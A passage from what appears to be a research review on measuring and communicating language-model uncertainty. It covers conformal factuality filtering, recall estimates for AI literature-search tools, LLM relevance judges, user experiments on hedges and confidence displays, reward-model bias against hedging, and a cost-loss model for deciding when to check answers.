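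Unlike F1, expression accuracy penalises constant hedging. When the researchers gave Llama-3-8B ten examples of hedged answers in the prompt, it marked 86.2% of unknown facts as uncertain in short answers but stated only 23.4% of known facts correctly. Its expression accuracy fell from 55.8% to 47.6%. The measure's weakness is that it weights known and unknown facts in proportion to their number, so a model that knows 95% of the facts would lose at most five points by never hedging.

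### Deleting doubtful claims

A developer can also remove doubtful claims automatically and set the threshold so that most answers contain no errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. Split each answer into claims and score how likely each claim is to be true.
2. Take a set of answers with checked claims. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true.
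3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of answers and α is the acceptable failure rate. With 99 answers and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below the chosen threshold.

If the new answer is like the checked ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. That threshold therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen one, in which case every remaining claim is true. The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated, but with poor scores the method deletes more true claims.

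The guarantee is stricter than 90% precision, because an answer counts as a failure if it contains even one false claim. With GPT-4, the method raised the share of error-free answers from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on search-engine questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. If a fifth of the questions concerned medicine and only half of those answers were free of errors, the method could still reach 90% overall by getting everything else right. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension with guarantees for separate groups of questions.

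Conformal factuality doesn't protect recall in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that an answer with every claim deleted counts as factual. They tested the method on answers that models wrote with reference texts available, and found that high factuality targets often left little or nothing of the answer. They propose reporting the share of answers that aren't empty and the share of those non-empty answers that contain no errors.

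For example, suppose the filter empties 40 of 100 answers, leaves 50 with only true claims and leaves 10 with an error. The standard measure is 90%, as promised, because only 10 of the 100 answers contain an error. But those 10 are among the 60 answers that still have text, so a user who receives any text has a 17% chance of getting an error. Chen and colleagues also measure whether the filtered answer still has enough correct information to answer the question, since several true but trivial claims might not answer it.

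The guarantee can fail when the checked answers differ from the new ones. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims from GPT-4, then applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones had the same effect. Adding similar false claims to the checked answers could restore the guarantee, but it left many more answers empty.

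*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to lose less information by steering the model towards answers made up of high-scoring claims, instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports more useful answers at the same target, particularly when claims depend on each other, like the steps of a calculation.

These methods all delete low-scoring claims, so the reader doesn't learn what the model was uncertain about. A developer could instead keep those claims and hedge them. The guarantee would then apply to the unhedged claims.

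### Search results and what they miss

When someone asks a model to find articles, they need to know how likely each listed article is to be relevant and how much the search may have missed. Precision is the share of listed articles that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant articles that are listed. A model with calibrated probabilities of relevance can estimate both.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 articles and shows ten, with probabilities that add up to 7. It should expect about seven of them to be relevant, so expected precision is 0.70. To estimate recall, it also needs the probabilities of the 990 articles it didn't show:

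Expected recall ≈ sum for shown items / (sum for shown items + sum for unshown items)

| Average probability of the 990 unshown articles | Relevant articles expected among them | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 7 / 16.9 = 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 7 / 7.99 = 0.88 |

The user would see the same ten articles with the same probabilities in both cases. A difference of less than one percentage point in probabilities the user never sees determines whether the search found most of the literature or less than half of it.

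*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) proposes a rule based on this calculation for deciding when people screening documents can stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) notes that the estimate assumes a well-calibrated model.

That assumption often fails. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities instead of text. Its vendor describes it as calibrated. Jev gave some passages a probability of relevance above 0.9, but human assessors considered only 66% of those passages relevant. If all ten articles in the example had come from that group, precision would have been about 0.66 instead of more than 0.9.

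Errors at the bottom of the scale matter more for recall, because a relevant item with a probability of 0 adds nothing to the estimate of what the search missed. Jev gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 of the 2,786 passages, and 158 of these contradicted the assessors. Items that the tool never scored also add nothing to the estimate. Zhuang and colleagues gave the models only the top 100 results of a keyword search for each query, so an estimate based on those scores can cover only those results.

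They then adjusted the probabilities with a two-parameter correction that stretches and shifts the scale. Fitted on 2019 queries, it reduced Jev's Brier score on 2021 queries from 0.213 to 0.147. But on four collections from other fields, the same correction raised the average score from 0.197 to 0.214. Those collections used a different cut-off for relevance, which may explain some of the failure, but users also differ in what they consider relevant.

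Better probabilities can help a tool decide how many results to show. Zhuang and colleagues chose each list's length to maximise expected F1, which means adding an item only if its probability is more than half the current F1. (The SimpleQA F-score creates a similar threshold for answering.) With corrected probabilities, Jev's lists had an average F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.506 for always showing ten items and 0.778 for the best possible cut-offs. F1 makes more sense here than for hedges, because showing everything would make the relevant items hard to find and would score badly when relevant items are rare.

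To check an estimate of recall, someone has to examine a sample of the items the tool did not show. Suppose the tool shows ten of 1,000 articles, and seven of the ten are relevant. A reviewer then reads 300 of the other 990 at random and finds three more relevant articles. The best estimate is that the tool missed about ten, which gives a recall of 0.41. But any number from 3 to about 25 is plausible, so recall could be between 0.22 and 0.70. Even if the reviewer found none, the tool could easily have missed eight, which would put recall below one half.

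*Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) acknowledges this drawback and proposes modelling how quickly relevant documents become rarer further down the ranking. People then need to read fewer documents, but the method relies on the pattern continuing among the unread ones.

### Evidence on AI search tools

Some tools try to estimate what they missed. According to *Eliot* (2026), a white paper for the literature-search tool Undermind describes estimates of search completeness. Such estimates would be valuable if accurate, because the recall of AI search tools varies greatly.

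*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) presents results from a continually updated review for a US health agency. In 18 studies of 22 search tools, median recall was 17% (range 0% to 97%) and median precision was 7% (range 0% to 94%). The review last searched for studies in October 2025, so these medians don't describe the best tools of late 2026. The ranges are more informative, because a user with no estimate for their own search can't know which end of the range it is near.

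In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder compared the tool Elicit with traditional searches for four reviews and found that it had high precision but low recall. Users can easily overrate such a search, because most of the results they open are relevant and they can't tell from those results which articles are missing.

The articles a search misses may also differ from those it finds. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested whether five AI tools could find the 102 articles covered by a review, and the tools found recent articles more often than older ones. A single recall figure could therefore be about right overall and still mislead someone interested in early work. "This search probably missed many articles from before 2000" would be a more useful warning than "recall is about 60%".

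Adam notes that researchers can evaluate these tools only in retrospect, by checking whether the tools find studies that earlier reviews included. Any errors in those reviews therefore distort the scores. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that citations are a poor standard for recall because authors also cite papers for reasons unrelated to the topic. A tool's measured recall can fall because it missed an irrelevant citation, and its measured precision can fall because it found a relevant paper that the authors overlooked. The study also reports that a system that reads the whole starting paper and follows its references achieved about ten times the recall of a plain keyword search.

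### Using models to judge relevance

Having a language model judge the unshown items would make large samples practical, but models tend to overrate relevance. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors on two sets of search results. When judging passages as either relevant or not relevant, the models overrated 19% to 45% of them and underrated 2% to 11%. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), a model's rating differed from the human one by at least two grades for 1,009 of 4,412 passages, and was too high in 92.2% of those cases.

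The models' confidence did little to reveal these mistakes. On the 2019 queries, Qwen-3-8B's confidence averaged 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it incorrectly called one relevant. Yu and colleagues also asked the models which of two passages was more relevant, then swapped the order. The models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of pairs, and in about three-quarters of these cases their confidence was above 0.95 both times.

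A lenient judge can still compare search systems well if it is equally lenient to all of them. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues had a model judge results from 77 runs by 19 teams. The resulting system rankings correlated highly with those based on human judgments, although the humans were stricter.

Estimating what a search missed is different because it depends on the absolute number of relevant items. In the example where only about one of the 990 unshown articles is relevant, a judge that wrongly accepted 2% of the others would report about 21 missed articles, and estimated recall would drop from 0.88 to 0.25. Articles far down the ranking may be easier to reject than the passages Yu and colleagues used, but when relevant items are this rare, even a very low false positive rate produces more false positives than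 there are relevant items. A person should therefore check every unshown item the model accepts and a sample of those it rejects.

### Uncertainty as part of a complete answer

All the measures so far score an answer's content separately from how well it communicates uncertainty. Nakarmi, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance is not enough*, propose combining the two. They built a system that answers residents' questions about water quality, and worked with community members to define *completeness*. A complete answer gives a person everything they need to understand what the information means for them, including what remains uncertain.

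They argue that an answer that leaves out its uncertainty is missing something the reader needs, because the omission makes readers more confident than the evidence warrants. For example, someone who learns that their tap water is below the legal limit for lead might also need to know that the figure comes from a single sample. Scoring uncertainty separately would imply that an answer could be complete without stating its limits.

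Two annotators rated 648 answers for completeness on a five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.65. Many of their disagreements concerned undefined jargon and poorly reported uncertainty. Standard automatic relevance scores explained only about 1% of the variation in the ratings, which supports the claim that a relevant answer can still be incomplete. A language model's ratings correlated at 0.41 with the human ratings, rising to 0.73 after the model was trained on some of the human ratings.

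The evidence that the system produces more complete answers is weak. Its average rating was about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for a basic system, but the basic system was rated on only four answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The system also found and filled many gaps in its evidence without any detectable gain in completeness.

A single rating for completeness, like Full Fact's mark for transparency, doesn't show a developer what to fix, but Nakarmi and colleagues' argument doesn't require one. An evaluator could add the important limitations to the list of facts that an answer needs, and count them towards recall. For example, "The result comes from one sample" would be a needed fact, just like the lead level itself, and a vague "results may vary" would earn no credit for it.

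## What readers do with expressed uncertainty

Stating an answer's limitations helps only if the reader responds to them. Researchers study this by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers from a model and recording which ones they accept. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting right answers and rejecting or checking wrong ones.

The *acceptance gap* is the percentage of a model's right answers that people accept minus the percentage of its wrong answers that they accept. Suppose both figures are 80% without hedges. If hedges lower both to 50%, people have become more cautious but still can't tell which answers are right, and the gap stays at zero. If hedges lower only the acceptance of wrong answers to 50%, people are better off, and the gap rises to 30 points.

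### Default answers sound too reliable

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. When people read the model's default explanations, they overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match the model's internal confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

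This result is encouraging for hedging, but it depends on the model's internal confidence being informative about the test questions. People only gave a probability, so the result doesn't show how they would have used the answers.

### Hedges in random places

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured decisions in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They had 404 US crowdworkers answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. The AI answered four of the eight questions correctly.

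One of the three AI groups saw no hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
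| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly lowered readers' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not significant. The group without AI did best, but this mainly reflects how often the AI was wrong.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Trusting every answer a little less wouldn't have helped either, because half the AI's answers were wrong and people would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. However, the groups as a whole did not differ significantly in how often they searched.

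First-person hedges may also have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again. Impersonal hedges seem to have had more effect on the individual answers that contained them, because people in that group agreed with the AI 85% of the time when it didn't hedge and 71% when it did. These comparisons are rough, since some come from separate statistical models and the split by right and wrong answers was exploratory.

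Of the 186 people who saw the hedges, 102 took them to mean that the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few discounted the hedges because they thought the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, much as people discount each other's hedges as politeness.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) varied where the hedges appeared, using recordings of a puzzle game in which a human helper told GPT-4.1 which pieces to place. The helper could see the target pattern but not the pieces or the board. GPT-4.1 could see the 24 pieces, many of them similar, but not the target. When an instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" fit two pieces, GPT-4.1 often placed one and repeated the helper's vague description.

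The researchers then showed these exchanges to 210 UK adults, who took the helper's point of view. For each move, they estimated the probability that GPT-4.1 had placed the intended piece and rated how confident the model sounded. They also chose whether to carry on, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only carrying on counted as accepting the move. GPT-4.1 had placed the intended piece in only about 36% of the moves.

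Each person saw one of five versions. "Description" means that the message also described exactly which piece GPT-4.1 had placed.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Acceptance gap (points) | How confident it sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 85.5 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 85.7 |
| Description and experimenters' hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 58.5 |
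| Description and model's hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 56.6 |
| Default message and visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 83.3 |

People who saw only the default message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The experimenters then used the answer key to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People who saw this version accepted 36% of wrong moves and did about as well as those who could see the board.

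However, the drop from 78% to 36% in acceptance of wrong moves reflects both the description and the hedges. The description alone lowered acceptance to 57%, because people could compare the piece with the one they wanted. GPT-4.1 still sounded as confident as before. The hedges account for the remaining 21 points, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.049).

People still accepted some errors even when no hedge was misplaced. They accepted the wrong moves that the experimenters hedged 34% of the time, compared with 59% when the same moves came with only a description.

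A real system has no answer key, so the researchers also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. In a separate request, they had asked GPT-4.1 for a probability for each of the 24 pieces, and they added a hedge when those probabilities were widely spread. This policy hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, a warning precision of 69%. The next table compares acceptance of the same moves with and without this policy.

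| Type of move | Description alone | Description and model's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The 16-point drop on hedged wrong moves was not significant. The drop from 87% to 49% on hedged right moves is larger, but it comes from only 13 moves and the researchers did not test it separately. They conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is only suggestive, because people were not significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than with descriptions alone, though they were significantly worse than with the experimenters' hedges.

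The warning precision of 69% is also only slightly better than random hedging would have achieved, because about 64% of the moves were wrong. Poelitz and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's confidence on these moves had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The experiment therefore tested hedges that carried almost no information. A model whose hedges matched its errors more closely might have helped people more.

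### Why placement matters so much

People interpreted the hedges in much the same way wherever they fell. GPT-4.1 got a confidence rating of 36 on the wrong moves that the experimenters hedged, 34 on the wrong moves hedged by the model's policy, and 35 on the right moves hedged by that policy. If a hedge lowers acceptance by the same amount *d* wherever it appears, its effect on the acceptance gap is

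Increase in gap = d × (warning recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose d is 25 points, about the drop on the wrong moves that the experimenters hedged. Hedging half the wrong moves and none of the right ones would then widen the gap by 12.5 points. The actual increase was 16 points.

Poelitz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median. GPT-4.1 would hedge 57% of its wrong moves and 46% of its right ones, which would widen the gap by only about 3 points. The newer GPT-5.5 would hedge 68% of its wrong moves and 41% of its right ones, which would widen the gap by about 7 points.

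The models' uncertainty responded more to some causes of error than to others. When the researchers made instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all made more errors and spread their probabilities more widely. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the target, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points at each step, but the spread barely increased. The models often switched to a single look-alike and were almost as confident in it. A hedge based on that confidence would not alert readers to the error, much as repeated sampling does not expose a wrong answer that a model always gives.

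The experiment is a limited guide to live use. People judged recorded moves, and their choices had no effect on the game. In a real game, asking GPT-4.1 to explain a right move would take a few seconds, but the experiment counted asking as a failure to accept the move, the same as undoing it. A live helper could also learn over time whether the hedges were worth acting on.

People also preferred the default message, although it served them worst. They rated the smoothness of the interaction at 4.08 out of 5 with that message, 3.29 with the experimenters' hedges and 3.00 with the board visible, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have kept the default.

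### What people think confidence means

A number is less vague than a hedge, but people may still not know what it refers to. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about possible confidence displays. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

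These differences could affect whether people check an answer. Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right has a reason to check an important answer, while someone who thinks the system has already checked it does not.

The researchers also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, most often by looking up more information or reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. People may therefore want a confidence display without using it as their main way to check answers.

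In the experiment, 5,151 US adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong plant answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Some people saw no indicator and some saw icons for sources. Others saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. High and low confidence each appeared with both right and wrong answers, so people could not use the confidence shown to tell whether an answer was correct.

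On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, a similarly small difference. The type of confidence indicator slightly affected their trust and overall impressions.

The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked again about trust and overall impressions, but not about accuracy. The differences between indicators disappeared, and correctness became by far the strongest influence on their ratings.

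Indicators are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, so the disappearance of the effects after the reveal doesn't show that indicators are useless. The small effects before the reveal are more informative, but they may understate what an indicator can do, because people saw a single static screenshot and had no decision to make.

Misplaced confidence may lower people's trust once the correct answer is revealed. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues report that confident wrong answers caused the steepest falls. Part of the difference could be that high confidence had raised people's trust to begin with.

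### Showing which part is doubtful

One interviewee suggested highlighting the less certain parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 US graduates and eight medical questions from the same collection Kim and colleagues used. The AI was again right on half of them, and participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

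| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). The step-by-step diagram led people to check less. They clicked links and searched the web less often, and one said the tool had already summarised all the key information. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no display.

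Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, it was a poor substitute for looking elsewhere, since accuracy didn't improve. The model's uncertainty estimates may have been to blame, because the researchers deliberately kept its overconfidence on wrong answers. The differences between displays are also hard to attribute to the level of detail alone, because the word highlights came from token probabilities, the other two displays used numbers the model stated, and each display looked different.

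More detailed guidance may still help people who have already decided to check something. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people two long AI-written texts and allowed them five checks on each. One text had a low, medium or high confidence label on every sentence, and the other came with a ranked list of specific details to check and an explanation of how each might be wrong.

The ranked list reduced the average number of checks spent on error-free details from 1.75 to 0.13 out of five, and the average time from 29 minutes to 22. The share of checks that ended in the right judgment rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the difference was not significant with so few participants. Several participants worried that the list would make them ignore everything else, and one said there was no way they would check a sentence it left unmarked. A list like this therefore needs high warning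 recall as well as high precision.

### Explanations that persuade

Another way to express doubt is to give reasons why an answer might be wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose high school graduates, who would understand the explanations but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

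| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

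Their figures don't fully support this. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone (47.3%), against 41.9% with the full reasoning and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. The acceptance gap was 21 points for both the full reasoning and the two-sided arguments. The reasoning led people to accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments also led them to reject more wrong ones. The second pattern is preferable where errors have serious consequences. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance. The main text gives no significance tests.

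More worryingly, reasoning that people found helpful persuaded them to accept answers without making their judgments more accurate. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and their judgments were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time.

### Where the results agree and conflict

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Poelitz and colleagues, and Warren and colleagues, expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence in the AI. Helping people tell right answers from wrong ones was much harder. The table shows the acceptance gap, in points, without and with each expression of doubt. The tasks differ, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

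| Study | Expression of doubt | Gap without | Gap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedges at random | 36 | 41 |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal hedges at random | 28 | 31 |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Hedges only on wrong moves | 22 | 37 |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Hedges from the model's uncertainty | 22 | 10 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | One score for the answer | 31 | 22 |
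| Villavicencio and colleagues | A score for each step | 31 | 30 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Highlighted words | 31 | 31 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 6 | 21 |

Hedging only wrong moves produced the largest increase and the only statistically significant change in the table. That change is no longer significant under the researchers' strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

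Random hedges improved people's answers to medical questions, but hedges that were little better than random did not help in the puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues describe the medical study as finding no gain in accuracy, but the original paper reports a gain of nearly nine points. The opportunity to check answers probably explains much of the difference between the medical and puzzle results. Even a misplaced hedge on a medical answer could lead someone to a source that settled the question. People judging the puzzle had nothing to look up, so a misplaced hedge could only mislead them.

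But being able to check isn't enough, because Villavicencio and colleagues gave people links and web search too, and their displays didn't improve accuracy. One untested explanation is that a detailed diagram can look like the result of a check, whereas "I'm not sure" leaves the question open. The two studies also used different AI answers.

All four studies in the table used an AI that was wrong at least half the time, which makes caution look better than it would with a more accurate system. In the study by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. For impersonal hedges, the drop was 11.7 points and the gain was 15.2. If those effects stayed the same, first-person hedges placed at random would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones would stop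 helping at about 57%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal ones by about 9.

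## Testing a score against what users need

Developers want higher uncertainty scores partly because they expect users to benefit. To test this, an evaluator has to choose a measure of benefit and check whether users of higher-scoring models do better on it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* lists trust, satisfaction and task accuracy as things that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve. But one can rise while another falls. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, for example, people preferred the default message even though it served them worst.

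| Measure of benefit | How a system could do well without helping |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Sound certain |
| Trust | Sound certain about errors that users won't discover |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Make people check every answer, however long it takes |
| Time spent checking | Never warn anyone |
| Harm avoided | Decline all risky questions, even those it could answer |

Harm avoided is closest to what users need, but it is hard to observe. A wrong drug dose may do damage weeks later or not at all, and serious harm is so rare that most experiments would record none. Decision accuracy and checking time are much easier to measure, and together they can stand in for harm if the evaluator assigns a penalty to each mistake and each check.

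Scoring by accuracy alone already means treating a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. In prostate cancer screening, their example, a missed case can lead to death, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

### Preference for confident answers

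People usually rate an answer before they know whether it is right, and a confident tone can then influence them as much as the content does. In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, the displayed confidence affected accuracy ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale when they learned the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when they learned it was wrong. A trust survey can therefore give very different results depending on whether users have discovered the errors.

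People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to what they trust. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but in the experiment percentages got the lowest initial trust ratings and labels got the highest.

Ulmer and colleagues cite studies of human speakers in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while hedged statements built more lasting trust. A long study that tells participants whether answers were right might therefore favour hedging where a quick survey would not. But many chatbot users never learn that an answer was wrong, so their trust may never adjust.

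Asking people how confident a model sounds doesn't solve the problem either. When Poelitz and colleagues added hedges to wrong moves, people rated the model's confidence 50 points lower out of 100, but their estimates of the chance that the move was right fell by only 17 points.

Reward models provide indirect evidence about preferences. Developers train them to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then use their scores to train chatbots. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. They argue that a capable reward model should rank the possible answers in this order:

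1. right, without a hedge;
2. right, with a hedge;
3. wrong, with a hedge;
4. wrong, without a hedge.

All five reward models preferred wrong answers without a hedge to wrong answers with one. Their accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer contained a hedge.

The first result might arise partly because the reward models misclassified some wrong answers as right, in which case it would make sense for them to score those answers higher without a hedge. This explains the second result less well, because the reward models had picked some of those right answers until the researchers added the hedge. Three of the five reward models share a training pipeline, so their agreement is not entirely independent evidence.

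Fein and colleagues then found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged from unhedged answers, and removed it. Afterward, the reward models scored unhedged answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on those they had ranked wrongly. They apparently encoded some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general penalty on hedging had outweighed it. An evaluator who validated an uncertainty score against a reward model with this penalty could favour scores that discourage hedging.

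### What a warning is worth to one user

Weather forecasters have long used a simple model to work out what a warning is worth. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can either pay a fixed cost to protect against bad weather or risk a larger loss. The same reasoning applies to someone deciding whether to check a language model's answer.

Suppose checking costs c and acting on a wrong answer loses L. If the answer has probability q of being wrong, the user pays c by checking and loses qL on average by not checking. They should therefore check when

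q > c/L

If a wrong date would cause an hour of extra work and checking takes three minutes, c/L is 0.05, so the user should check any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. A user whose c/L is below 0.402 should check both kinds, and one whose c/L is above 0.640 should check neither. The hedges change the best action only for users whose c/L is between those figures, who should check the hedged answers and accept the rest.

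The next table gives the expected loss per answer as a fraction of L. Without hedges, the user's best policy is to check every answer or none, whichever has the lower expected loss. "Perfect warnings" would mark every wrong answer and no right ones.

| c/L | Best policy with hedges | Cost without hedges | Cost with hedges | Cost with perfect warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Check everything | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
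| 0.45 | Check hedged answers | 0.443 | 0.411 | 0.199 |
| 0.50 | Check hedged answers | 0.443 | 0.419 | 0.222 |
| 0.60 | Check hedged answers | 0.443 | 0.436 | 0.266 |
| 0.70 | Check nothing | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.310 |

At a c/L of 0.5, a user without hedges should check nothing and lose L on each of the 44.3% of answers that are wrong. With hedges, the user checks the 17.1% of answers that are hedged, losing 0.5L on each, and still loses L on each of the 33.4% of answers that are wrong but unhedged. The hedges therefore reduce the average loss per answer from 0.443L to 0.419L, or by about 5%.

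The hedges save the most for a user whose c/L equals the overall error rate, 0.443. Richardson shows that a yes-or-no forecast gives this user a share of the possible saving equal to its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. Here the hit rate is warning recall, which exceeds the false-alarm rate by about 14 percentage points, so even this user gets only about 14% of what perfect warnings would save.

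These hedges are likely to help few people who are checking facts. If a mistake wastes an hour, the hedges help only when checking takes between 24 and 38 minutes. Richardson cites cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Users with ratios like these should check every answer from a model that is wrong 44% of the time, whether or not it hedges.

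The range moves down as models become more accurate. If only 10% of answers were wrong, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the hedges would help users whose ratios are between about 0.09 and 0.20, including the road gritters.

### What the cost model assumes

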